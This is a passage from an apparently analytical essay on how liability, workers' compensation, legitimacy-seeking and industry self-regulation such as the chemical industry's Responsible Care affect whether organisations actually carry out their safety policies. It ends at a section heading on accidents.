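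Employers could also recover some of the money by paying lower wages. In 1911, one Washington employer predicted that employers would eventually take a proposed two-cent contribution out of their workers' pay. To test this, Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years in three dangerous industries, controlling for product prices and other influences. For every extra cent of expected benefits, hourly earnings fell by about 1.7 cents in coal, roughly enough to cover the employer's insurance, and by about one cent in lumber. Wages in the unionised building trades did not fall. Unions seem to have protected coal miners' wages as well, though that result depends on how the economists set up the analysis.

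Employers who pass on the cost in this way may still have an incentive to prevent accidents. Wages fall because the law promises benefits to every worker in the state, but an employer's payments depend on how many of his own workers get hurt, as do his premiums if the insurer adjusts them for his accident record. He can pay the lower wage and still save money by preventing an accident.

Not all of the employers' support was voluntary. New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory law in 1911, and most states then let employers choose whether to join. Employers who refused lost all three of their old defences.

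Fishback and Kantor also examined why some states acted sooner than others. They estimated the chance that a state without a compensation law would adopt one in a given year, holding other influences constant. A law limiting employers' defences raised that chance by 7.9 percentage points. More litigation and higher liability premiums also raised it, but having more dangerous industries made little difference. Legislatures were responding more to what accidents cost employers than to the danger itself.

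Workers had helped to create those costs, because unions had campaigned for years for the laws that weakened the defences. Union strength had a larger relative effect on adoption than anything else Fishback and Kantor measured. Rosner and Markowitz (2020), in *A Short History of Occupational Safety and Health in the United States*, likewise treat safety as part of labour's long fight for better conditions. The Army's integration was similar, in that campaigners had removed the quota before the Korean War made segregation unworkable.

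### What the companies did

Large firms began to put guards on their machines and hire engineers to run safety departments. They formed committees of managers and workers to look for hazards, and required hard hats and safety glasses. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned.

U.S. Steel, the country's largest steelmaker, set up a central safety committee in 1908 and a voluntary scheme to pay injured workers in 1910. The state compensation laws came too late to explain the timing, although the wider growth in liability might. Journalists had also been criticising the company over deaths in its mills, so it may have wanted to repair its reputation.

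Aldrich credits rising accident costs with starting the modern decline in injuries. By 1937–39 the steel industry's injury rate had fallen from 44.1 to 11.7 per million hours, and its death rate from 0.40 to 0.13. Injury rates across manufacturing fell by about 38 per cent between 1926 and 1939.

Workers were also moving between jobs less often, so fewer were new and inexperienced. Electrification brought better lighting and safer ways of delivering power to machines. Econlib's *Job Safety* attributes much of the long decline to rising incomes, since richer workers can afford to insist on safer jobs. A national trend cannot show how much of the improvement came from the laws, so the comparisons between states matter.

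### Machinery deaths fell and coal deaths rose

In 1976 Chelius published a study of deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in twenty-six states between 1900 and 1940. He chose these deaths because the states recorded them consistently on standard death certificates, and 87 per cent of them happened at work. He divided each state's deaths by its labour force, compared the result with the national rate and controlled for safety regulations. According to Fishback and Kantor's account of the study, both employers' liability laws and workers' compensation reduced the death rate.

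Chelius's measure has a serious weakness, because the size of a state's labour force is a poor guide to how many hours its people spent near dangerous machines, and those hours changed differently from state to state. David Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 with more controls. He reproduced Chelius's result with the original methods, but under other specifications the effect was smaller and he could not rule out that it was zero. Buffum did find that the federal liability law reduced accidents on the railways. The evidence that compensation made factories safer is therefore suggestive, but weaker than one might expect from the steel industry's figures.

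In coal mining, by contrast, laws that made employers liable for accidents were associated with higher death rates. Fishback studied the twenty-three leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, in a 1987 paper and again in 1992. He had better data than Chelius, because federal agencies recorded how many hours and days miners worked. He controlled for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes. In the 1992 version, a workers' compensation law was associated with a 28 per cent higher death rate, and an employers' liability law with a 20 per cent higher one. Buffum found increases of 19 and 25 per cent in a sample he compiled independently.

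Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent the accident. Mining companies paid coal loaders and pick miners by the ton. A miner who stopped to set new props under the roof earned less that day, and the roof sometimes fell on men who tried to finish loading a car first. Under the old rules, a miner hurt in this way could expect little or no payment, because his employer would plead contributory negligence. Compensation reduced his loss if he was hurt. Economists call the result moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears part of the loss.

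The mine owner now had more reason to prevent roof falls, but no cheap way to do so. Somebody had to watch the roof constantly, and the miner was already there. A mine foreman might walk all day to visit sixty men, while a factory foreman could see the same number in two hours or watch them from a catwalk. A factory owner could also bolt a guard to a machine, which would work even if the operator was careless. In terms of the rule, a factory owner could lower p₁ cheaply, but in a mine the cost C of enough supervisors exceeded the compensation they would have saved.

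Mining companies responded to the new costs. At the Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia, accident payments rose from about $0.97 to $1.70 per $100 of payroll after the state's law took effect in 1919, and the company began to give safety more prominence in its reports. Mines earned lower insurance premiums by setting up first-aid teams and adding safety training. But Fishback and Kantor conclude from the death rates that such efforts were either cosmetic or insufficient. If the companies carried them out faithfully, insurers were rewarding means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows a practice that does not achieve its goal.

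Fishback and Kantor defend the moral-hazard account against the objection that a miner killed at work could not collect compensation. They answer that only one in fifty to one in a hundred accidents was fatal. A miner who hurried was probably thinking of a bruise or a broken leg, but some of the men who took that risk died.

Two other problems are harder to answer. Fishback and Kantor acknowledge that better reporting might explain part of the increase. Also, in the 1987 paper, the increase was 20 to 23 per cent in states with a government insurance fund, but smaller and not statistically significant in states without one. Moral hazard does not obviously explain that difference, unless the states with funds also paid more generous benefits. Aldrich offers a simpler explanation for coal's slow progress, which is that many mining firms were small and saw little financial return from a lower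 accident rate.

Still, the argument about control fits the decline in explosions, the only danger in coal mines that did lessen. Aldrich credits technologies from the federal Bureau of Mines, which a company could install without supervising every miner's room.

Fishback and Kantor argue that the rise in deaths did not make miners worse off, because the miners had chosen to trade safety for earnings. This argument fails for any miner who misjudged the risk, such as one who expected a bruise when he could have been killed.

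### Later studies of deaths and injuries

Viscusi (1989), in work with Michael Moore, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. He estimated that fatality rates would rise by more than 20 per cent without workers' compensation, because higher premiums for dangerous workplaces gave employers an incentive to improve safety that outweighed any moral hazard.

But higher compensation benefits are often associated with more injuries overall. Chelius found this in 1967 data from 2,627 firms in thirteen states, and Smitha, in *Workplace Safety Laws and Injury Rates*, lists several later studies with the same result. Chelius could not tell whether workers had become careless. He doubted that they were simply reporting more injuries, because the government collected its injury data separately from compensation claims.

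Both findings could be right. A death usually costs an employer far more than a sprained ankle, so employers have more reason to prevent deaths. Workers can also exaggerate a sprain, but they have nothing to gain from dying. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because the coal studies also counted deaths. The employer's ability to control the hazard seems to matter too.

### Harms that never reach the employer's accounts

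The early compensation laws covered accidents but not occupational diseases. Dust in a miner's lungs might take twenty years to disable him. By then he could have worked for several companies, and none of them would have to pay. Fishback records that California began to cover occupational diseases in 1915, but only twenty-three states covered any by 1939. In the other states, an employer could ignore dust disease when working out what compensation would cost him.

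According to FindLaw, analysts generally accept that workers are unlikely to receive extra pay for most health risks. An article from the Cato Institute, which usually prefers markets to regulation, acknowledges that market forces may fail when workers do not know about a hazard. People outside the firm, including those an AI system might harm, have no wage to bargain over.

Employers have less incentive to prevent harm when compensation is due years later, even if everyone agrees on what caused the harm. At 5 per cent interest, a $1,000 payment due in thirty years is equivalent to about $230 today, and the manager who saves money by skipping a precaution may have retired before anyone files a claim.

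When disasters are rare, a careless firm and a careful one may both go decades without an accident, so an insurer who looks only at past claims will charge them the same. A firm also cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $1 million a year in total to those who might suffer the loss. But a firm with $50 million in assets can lose only that much, so it has a financial reason to spend no more than $50,000 a year on the precaution.

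## Norms adopted for approval while practice stays the same

Insurers, customers and officials may expect any respectable firm to have a safety department. This could give an employer a reason to open one even if it would never have to pay for a disease that workplace dust causes twenty years later. But outsiders can see the department much more easily than the dust, so an employer who wants only their approval can open the department without reducing the dust.

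Sociologists call this kind of approval legitimacy. It is outsiders' belief that an organisation acts properly, and it brings the organisation support and resources. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) gives the standard account of how seeking legitimacy separates policy from practice. Earlier researchers had often found that staff broke official rules and managers failed to carry out their own decisions. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why organisations kept adding rules and offices anyway.

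### How policy and practice come apart

Meyer and Rowan argue that people in modern societies share beliefs about which departments, professions and procedures a proper organisation has, and that laws, courts, universities and public opinion reinforce those beliefs. They call the beliefs "myths" because people take their usefulness for granted, whether or not the beliefs are true. In one of their examples, as safety became a public issue, with its own professionals and a place in laws and union demands, organisations set up safety programmes and hired the professionals.

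An organisation that adopts the expected structures protects itself from awkward questions and may find it easier to borrow money or attract donations. One that doesn't may look negligent. Meyer and Rowan point out that the owner of a building needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because without them he could be charged with negligence, and in the extreme case the state may close the building. A company can also benefit from economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes. The forecasts reassure investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can say they followed a prudent procedure.

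Liability can encourage empty precautions as well as real ones, because a finding of negligence may depend on whether the owner had put up a warning sign. Workers' compensation, by contrast, depends on whether somebody got hurt.

The expected structures then clash with the work, because the structures follow general rules while the work varies from case to case. A government curriculum may not suit the children in a particular classroom, and a bus company may have to run a route that hardly anyone uses. Outsiders also expect incompatible things. Several authorities may each claim the right to decide what a school teaches, and the school has to satisfy them all.

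Meyer and Rowan consider four ways of dealing with the clash and find a flaw in each:

- The organisation can refuse to do what outsiders expect. It then loses their support, and may not be able to prove that its own way works better.
- It can follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but then staff and clients soon find that they can't get things done.
- Its leaders can admit that the official structure doesn't fit the work, which destroys the approval they wanted from it.
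- They can promise reform, though this concedes that the present structure is inadequate.

Decoupling avoids these problems. The organisation keeps its official structure but lets people work however seems practical. Managers delegate to professionals and don't watch them closely. They define goals as activities, so a hospital's stated aim is to treat patients rather than cure them, and they avoid collecting figures on results. Organisations in the same industry can then look very similar on paper while working quite differently.

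Meyer and Rowan expect decoupled organisations to minimise inspection or make it a formality, because these organisations depend on good faith. Meyer and Rowan also expect outsiders to cooperate. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because this is easier and more predictable than finding out what happens inside.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard this gap between policy and practice as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation often solve its practical problems informally, sometimes against its own rules, and trusting them may be the most reasonable way to get their best work. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether society would benefit if organisations followed their policies more closely.

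An organisation can more easily adopt a policy without changing its practice when outsiders struggle to judge what it produces. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a manufacturer sells, but they can't easily tell whether a school has educated a particular graduate. If the same reasoning applies to safety, empty policies should be more common where the harm is rare or slow to appear. An insurer can judge a steelworks by how many hands are crushed there each year, but nobody can count the disasters that a chemical plant or an AI developer has prevented.

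Organisations may be partly responsible for how hard they are to judge. Meyer and Rowan note that American schools once gave fairly specific training, which outsiders judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later moved to vaguer services, which were judged by certification. Powerful firms also try to shape what is expected of them. Car makers, for instance, try to influence how courts decide whether a car is good enough for its maker to escape liability.

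Meyer and Rowan illustrated their argument with examples rather than measurements. They suggested tests, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms that attach economic forecasts to their plans. Other researchers had to find out how often organisations adopt policies for approval, and whether those policies usually leave practice unchanged.

### Coercion, imitation and professional training

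Meyer and Rowan say more about why an organisation conforms than about how it learns what to conform to. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) distinguish three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. They think the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main source of this similarity.

Coercive pressure comes from anyone with power over the organisation. A government may require certain accounting methods from anyone who wants a grant, and a large manufacturer may buy only from suppliers with a particular quality certificate. The second pressure is imitation, which is strongest when managers don't know what works and copy organisations that seem successful or prestigious. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study of a large bank that tended to copy highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives.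 The third pressure, which DiMaggio and Powell call normative, comes largely from professional training. Safety engineers who took similar courses will probably recommend similar arrangements to different employers.

These pressures probably don't lead to decoupling equally often. An organisation under coercion has to satisfy whoever is checking, so whether it decouples depends largely on what they check. Imitation seems more likely to produce an empty policy, because a manager can copy a rival's published policy without learning how the rival applies it. A professional who moves to a new firm knows the practice and may believe in it.

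Boxenbaum and Jonsson find it hard to say how well three decades of research support the claim that organisations become more alike, partly because researchers have measured different things. Studies of American schools found more similarity at the higher levels of administration than closer to the classroom, as one would expect if schools were decoupling policy from practice. But American colleges' programmes became less alike as their field matured. British public organisations largely complied with the pressures on them but converged much less on a common practice.

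### Early and late adopters

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied how civil-service reform spread among American cities from 1880 to 1935, to distinguish organisations that needed a new practice from those that followed expectations. Reformers wanted cities to hire staff by examination instead of giving jobs to the election winner's supporters. Cities adopted the reform quickly in states that required it. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and the reasons for adopting it seem to have changed. Before about 1915, a city's characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters were trying to solve their own problems. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that people had by then come to expect the reform of a properly run city.

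The evidence about the later cities is indirect. They may have had needs that the data did not capture, or their leaders may have watched the early adopters and decided that examinations worked. Late adoption also does not imply that practice stayed the same, because a mayor who introduced examinations only to look modern might still have had to hire the people who passed them.

In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study when they adopted total quality management and what form their programmes took. Under this method, staff continually measure and improve how they work. Early adopters adapted it to their own circumstances and became more efficient. Later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up the standard version. For example, an early adopter whose patients waited too long for test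 results might have built its programme around its laboratory, while a later adopter might have bought the usual training course and set up the usual committees, whatever its own problems were.

This is more direct evidence for a two-stage pattern, in which early adopters respond to their own needs and later ones to other people's expectations. But the evidence does not show what the later hospitals wanted. A manager who sincerely hoped to improve care might still choose the standard version because designing a new one would be expensive, or because accreditors would recognise it.

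If safety norms spread in the same way, the number of firms with a policy will be a poor guide to how much practice has changed. The first adopters will tend to have the hazard and use the policy to control it. Adoption may then speed up just as the policy becomes less relevant to what each new adopter needs. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a tipping point after which states adopt a norm because many others have. For safety norms, that point could therefore mark a fall in the average quality of adoption. Each later adopter still makes it harder for the remaining firms to argue that the norm is unreasonable.

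### Vague laws and unenforced treaties

Governments can create an expectation without saying how to meet it. During the 1960s the United States banned several kinds of discrimination at work. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, followed the personnel practices of 52 organisations. She found that the civil rights mandates made arbitrary treatment of employees in general look illegitimate, and that more employers then adopted formal grievance procedures for non-union workers. The mandates' effect extended beyond discrimination, because a grievance procedure lets a worker challenge a dismissal or punishment on other grounds too.

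Edelman explained the role of vague law in a second article, in 1992. The law banned discrimination by employers but gave them little guidance on how to comply. They created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which they could show to a court or an official as evidence of good faith. Because many employers did this, they helped decide what counted as compliance. A manager could set up the office and still promote the same people as before.

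The offices may still have been useful. Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise the 1992 article as finding that employers changed their structures first and their practices afterwards. A new office can have effects that the manager who approved it did not intend, because its staff need something to do and employees can bring complaints to it. An employer's policy might therefore have seemed symbolic a year after the law passed but not ten years later.

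International human-rights treaties make empty promises even easier. A government that ratifies one earns some approval abroad, and the treaty bodies usually have no power to punish it for violations. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) compared ratification with records of state repression in more than a hundred countries. Ratification did not generally lead to better treatment of citizens, and sometimes conditions worsened after it. They argued that governments could use ratification to deflect criticism. But countries with closer ties to international civil society, such as human-rights organisations, tended to treat their citizens better. They thought the treaties might contribute to this indirectly, because activists can hold a government to a promise even if it never meant to keep it.

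The link between ratification and repression is hard to interpret. Some governments may have ratified because they were already being criticised for growing abuses. Monitors may also have become better at finding abuses over the same years, which would make a country look worse even if nothing had changed. The study gives good reason to doubt that ratification improves conduct by itself, but weaker evidence that it makes conduct worse.

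### Faithful practice that misses its goal

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) measured means-ends decoupling, the gap between a faithfully followed policy and its goal, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* They asked 708 private US workplaces when each had adopted various diversity measures, and matched the answers to three decades of employers' federal reports on the race and sex of their staff. They could then compare the share of women and of Black people in management before and after each measure.

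Some common measures did little, including diversity training to reduce managers' bias and performance reviews that judged managers on diversity. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The largest and broadest gains followed when employers made particular people responsible for the result, through an affirmative-action plan, a diversity committee or full-time diversity staff. Training and the other programmes also worked better where someone was responsible.

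Employers chose these measures themselves, so those that appointed a committee may already have been more determined to change. Following the same workplaces over time controls for constant differences between them, but not for changes such as a new chief executive who both appoints the committee and promotes more women. Some of the training may also have been perfunctory, in which case the failure was partly ordinary decoupling. Even so, an employer who held every planned session could not assume that the training was changing who became a manager.

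Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, connect the growth of means-ends decoupling to demands for accountability. When outsiders press organisations to align their practices with their policies, they monitor and evaluate more of their work, including work whose effects are hard to trace. Bromley and Powell expect this to complicate organisations' internal structures, keep them in a state of permanent reform and often divert money and time from their main goals. Under these conditions, a safety department could work hard but spend most of its effort demonstrating its activity to others.

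Wijen (2014) argues in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that attempts to stop organisations from cheating may make means-ends decoupling worse. He calls a field opaque when outsiders struggle to see what organisations do, work out what causes what, and measure the results. His main example is the voluntary sustainability standard, under which a firm earns a label for, say, responsibly caught fish or responsibly logged timber. Shoppers can't tell how a fish was caught, so a firm may be tempted to take the label without changing its methods. The people who run the standard respond with specific, uniform rules, strong incentives to obey them, and "best practices" for firms to copy.

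Wijen thinks these remedies help inspectors more than they help solve the problem. For example, a label for farms that aims to keep fertiliser out of rivers might require a ten-metre-wide strip of unploughed land beside every stream, because an inspector can measure it. The strip works where rain washes fertiliser across the surface, but where fertiliser escapes through underground drains, the farmer gives up the land and the river is no cleaner. Using less fertiliser might do more good, but the label doesn't reward that, and the farmer has little reason to think about the river once he has passed the inspection. Looser rules would let him choose the better method, but they would also let other farmers do nothing.

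Wijen suggests ways to reduce the trade-off, although he doesn't think anyone can remove it from a highly opaque field. Designers can consider how the rules affect the whole system, encourage firms to adopt the goal as their own, and write separate standards for different conditions. His argument is theoretical, and the studies of sustainability standards he cites found effects ranging from clear benefits to none or even harm. Opacity may explain these differences, as he proposes, but so may the quality of the standards.

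### Confusion inside the organisation

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, argue that decoupling can also happen without anyone intending it. They studied how 17 multinational companies handled corporate social responsibility, meaning social and environmental commitments beyond what the law and a company's own business require. They put companies of similar size in the same industry into groups of two or three. Each group contained at least one company that ratings agencies judged to be carrying out its policies and one that mostly wasn't. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and union representatives.

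Companies under the same pressures often behaved differently. Crilly and colleagues found two ways a gap between policy and practice arose when a company left its response to local managers without coordinating them. One was "faking it", which occurred where outsiders knew much less than managers about what the company did, and which depended on whether managers thought real compliance was in their interest. Crilly and colleagues cite a possible example of outsiders' ignorance from a report by the charity Christian Aid about British American Tobacco, whose labourers in Brazil and Kenya lacked protective clothing despite the company's formal health and safety policies.

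The other route was "muddling through", which occurred where outsiders made incompatible demands and managers disagreed about what the company should do. Each part of the company then tried its own solution, and the result did not match headquarters' policy. An executive at a chemicals company told the researchers that "we can't manage everything from the center".

Executives have an obvious reason to blame confusion rather than deceit. The researchers partly guarded against this by checking the interviews against internal documents, outsiders' accounts and ratings. But because they chose companies for their differing records, the study can't be used to estimate how common confusion or deceit is. The two can also be difficult to separate, since a head office that has heard for years that its factories ignore the safety policy, and still doesn't investigate, is no longer just confused.

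How to close the gap between policy and practice depends on its cause. More inspection should discourage managers who are faking compliance, since they rely on outsiders' ignorance. It would do less for managers who can't agree on what the policy requires, and might only document their disagreement. Those managers need clearer instructions, or someone with the authority to choose between conflicting demands.

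Crilly and colleagues also question the assumption that firms always want to keep outsiders ignorant. A company that complies has a reason to show outsiders what it does, because potential partners can't otherwise distinguish it from one that only pretends to comply. It might seek third-party certification, or work closely enough with campaigners for them to see its operations.

The gap between policy and practice can also close from inside, as András Tilcsik (2010) found at a government agency in a formerly communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal method for deciding budgets, while its established officials went on allocating money much as before. To maintain the official system, it recruited staff with the right training, and they believed in the method. As they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to use the system for real decisions. This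 is one case, and it depended on the newcomers gaining power. An organisation that hires safety specialists but keeps them away from its decisions could maintain the gap for much longer.

### When scrutiny makes an organisation comply

Closer scrutiny can lead an organisation to keep promises that were empty, or to stop making them. A simple model can show when each will happen. The model is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the studies above.

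Let L be the approval that an organisation gains by announcing a policy, after subtracting the cost of the announcement. B is the operational benefit of carrying out the practice, and C is its cost. If the organisation announces the policy without carrying it out, q is the chance that somebody notices, and S is what the organisation then loses. The organisation has three main options:

- announce the policy and carry it out, which is worth L + B − C
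- announce it only, which is worth L − qS
- do neither, which is worth 0

It could also carry out the practice without announcing it, which yields B − C. That is worse than doing both whenever L is positive.

The product qS measures scrutiny because it is the expected loss from an empty promise. If observers have a one in five chance of noticing and the loss from exposure would be 30, qS is 6. The table gives the best option and its value for three organisations at three levels of scrutiny.

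| | qS = 3 | qS = 6 | qS = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice pays for itself (B = 12, C = 10, L = 5) | Announce and practise (7) | Announce and practise (7) | Announce and practise (7) |
| Costly practice, modest approval (B = 3, C = 10, L = 5) | Announce only (2) | Do neither (0) | Do neither (0) |
| Costly practice, high approval (B = 3, C = 10, L = 8) | Announce only (5) | Announce only (2) | Announce and practise (1) |

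The practice gives the first organisation a net benefit of 2, so the organisation will carry it out at any level of scrutiny, including none. A mill owner whose machine guards save him money is in the same position.

The second organisation loses 7 by carrying out the practice and gains only 5 in approval, so keeping its promise would leave it 2 worse off than making none. It makes an empty promise while qS is below 5 and withdraws it once qS rises above 5. No amount of scrutiny will make it comply, because it can avoid scrutiny by promising nothing.

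The third organisation values approval at 8, more than the 7 it loses on the practice. It too prefers an empty promise when scrutiny is weak, but it does better by complying once qS exceeds 7. In general, scrutiny produces compliance only if qS and L both exceed C − B, the net cost of the practice. Campaigners who want compliance may therefore need to make the promise more valuable as well as easier to check, for instance by persuading customers to prefer firms that make it.

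Under moderate scrutiny, at qS = 6, the second organisation has withdrawn its promise while the third is still making an empty one. An observer might admire the third and criticise the second, although neither carries out the practice. A voluntary programme without outside inspection, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care was in its early years, would keep q low and let both go on making empty promises.

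The model leaves out several things that could change these results. It assumes that an organisation loses nothing by withdrawing its promise, but if the second organisation would lose more than 2 by doing so, it would comply once qS passed 7. L may also depend on q, because people give more credit to a promise when they know that someone is checking it. Better inspection could then raise both q and L and put the second organisation in the third's position. Meyer and Rowan, by contrast, think that inspection can itself damage confidence. The model also assumes that somebody in the organisation compares the options, which doesn't happen in a company that is muddling through.

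The model also defines compliance as simply carrying out the practice. If the practice is an ineffective training course, scrutiny can lead the third organisation to pay 10 for it without helping anyone the policy was meant to protect.

The second organisation can avoid the penalty by promising nothing, because the penalty applies only to organisations that have made a promise. If a regulator instead imposed an expected penalty of 8 on every organisation that failed to carry out the practice, whether or not it had announced a policy, neither announcing the policy nor carrying it out would be worth −8, and an empty promise would be worth −3 at best. Announcing the policy and carrying it out would still be worth −2, so the second organisation would comply.

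## Industry self-regulation to avoid outside regulation

Companies that expect a strict new law may agree on a common safety standard in the hope that legislators will leave them alone. Competitors don't usually help each other with safety costs, but they may do so if a disaster at one company would lead to regulation of them all.

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A firm with a perfect record could therefore lose the public's trust because of another company's accident. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter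 published by the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

King and Lenox compare the chemical industry's shared reputation to a common fishing ground, which any one user can ruin for the rest. Overfishing hurts the fishermen directly, but pollution hurts a chemical company only if people find out and blame the industry. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving their public image, even if they go on polluting.

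### Doing enough to forestall a law

People who want a stricter law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare this expense to the cost of entering a market. A company usually tries to keep a commercial rival out by making sure the rival would do badly if it entered. Firms facing a campaign for regulation instead make the public better off, so that it has less to gain from a law.

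In a simple version of the argument, the public campaigns only if

V × (T − t) > K

where T is the number of tonnes of pollution a law would remove, t is the number the firms remove voluntarily, V is the value of each tonne to the public, and K is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would make firms remove 100 tonnes of pollution, and that each tonne removed is worth $2 million to the public. A campaign for the law would cost $40 million and be certain to succeed. If the firms do nothing, the public will campaign, because the law would bring it $200 million in benefits. If the firms remove 80 tonnes voluntarily, the law would remove only 20 more, worth $40 million, so the public would make no net gain from campaigning. If removal costs $1 million a tonne, the firms spend $80 million instead of the $100 million needed to comply with the law.

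The public gains a net $160 million whether it campaigns or the firms self-regulate, because a successful campaign would bring it $200 million in benefits and cost $40 million. The firms keep all the savings. They must remove more pollution when campaigning costs less. They would have to remove 95 tonnes if a campaign cost only $10 million, and none if it cost $200 million. A well-organised environmental group can therefore reduce pollution without starting a campaign.

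Maxwell and colleagues tested whether firms regulate themselves to avoid outside regulation. They used data on releases of toxic chemicals and measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups. Firms reduced their releases more when that threat grew. The result fits the theory, although a growing conservation movement may also influence firms through their customers and employees.

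The argument assumes that the public can see how much the firms have done. If it can't, the firms may be able to prevent the law by announcing the removal of 80 tonnes but removing only 30.

### Free-riding

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, so each firm would rather leave the work to others.

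Suppose ten equal firms share the 80 tonnes. Each removes 8 tonnes for $8 million, compared with 10 tonnes for $10 million under the law. If one firm does nothing, the other nine can still prevent the law by removing about 8.9 tonnes each, which costs them less than complying with it. If two do nothing, the other eight must remove 10 tonnes each and only break even. If three do nothing, the other seven would do better to accept the law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, cite a theoretical study by Dawson and Segerson with a similar result, in which a critical number of firms keep a programme going although others free-ride on it. The calculation doesn't determine which firms free-ride, and the arrangement could fail while firms dispute this.

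A company can free-ride on a programme by staying out and still benefiting from the industry's better reputation, or by joining and not doing the work. King and Lenox explain that the worst polluters may be especially keen to join because membership makes them look like everyone else and lets them argue in court after an accident that they were following accepted practice. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an arrangement attracts the least desirable participants.

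Some firms have good reason to join an industry programme even if others benefit from it without doing their share. DuPont is so closely identified with chemicals that it has a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so it may still gain from joining. General Electric also makes chemicals but has less at stake, because few people think of it as a chemical company.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than a hundred management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of products and relations with neighbours.

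The codes specified what a firm had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" of no particular size. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a firm for failing to follow the codes. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. The association took what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, relying on meetings where executives of leading firms could put pressure on firms that lagged behind.

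Campaigners easily exposed plants' failure to follow the programme's disclosure rules. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a 1992 test in which the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

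### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which manufacturers must report, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its part of the industry. They measured how well known each firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

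Large and well-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members. So were firms whose plants were dirtier than expected, as adverse selection predicts.

After 1990, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this comparison relied on few cases.

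Comparing firms' records before and after Responsible Care began gives stronger evidence against the programme. After it began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. This gap remained significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But their data included only three years from before the programme, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully or already made the easiest cuts. Members did also reduce their emissions, as the industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted total.

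Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised the study because firms choose whether to join, so joining might look useless if the members were firms that found pollution hard to reduce. They also distrusted some of the production data, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (2013) covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from firms' reasons for joining, it used influences on membership that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if Dow Chemical faced local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it would have more reason to join, but that pressure should not change emissions from its plant in Louisiana. Economists call such an influence an instrumental variable. This instrument would give misleading results if Dow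 used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, or moved its dirtiest production there.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase would offset about four years of that decline. The size of the harm is uncertain, because their earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution relative to employment, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither they nor King and Lenox found that the programme reduced pollution.

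King and Lenox suggest that joining a self-regulation programme could make a firm pollute more, because membership eases the pressure from outsiders and the firm then puts less effort into controlling its emissions.

### Accidents at members' plants

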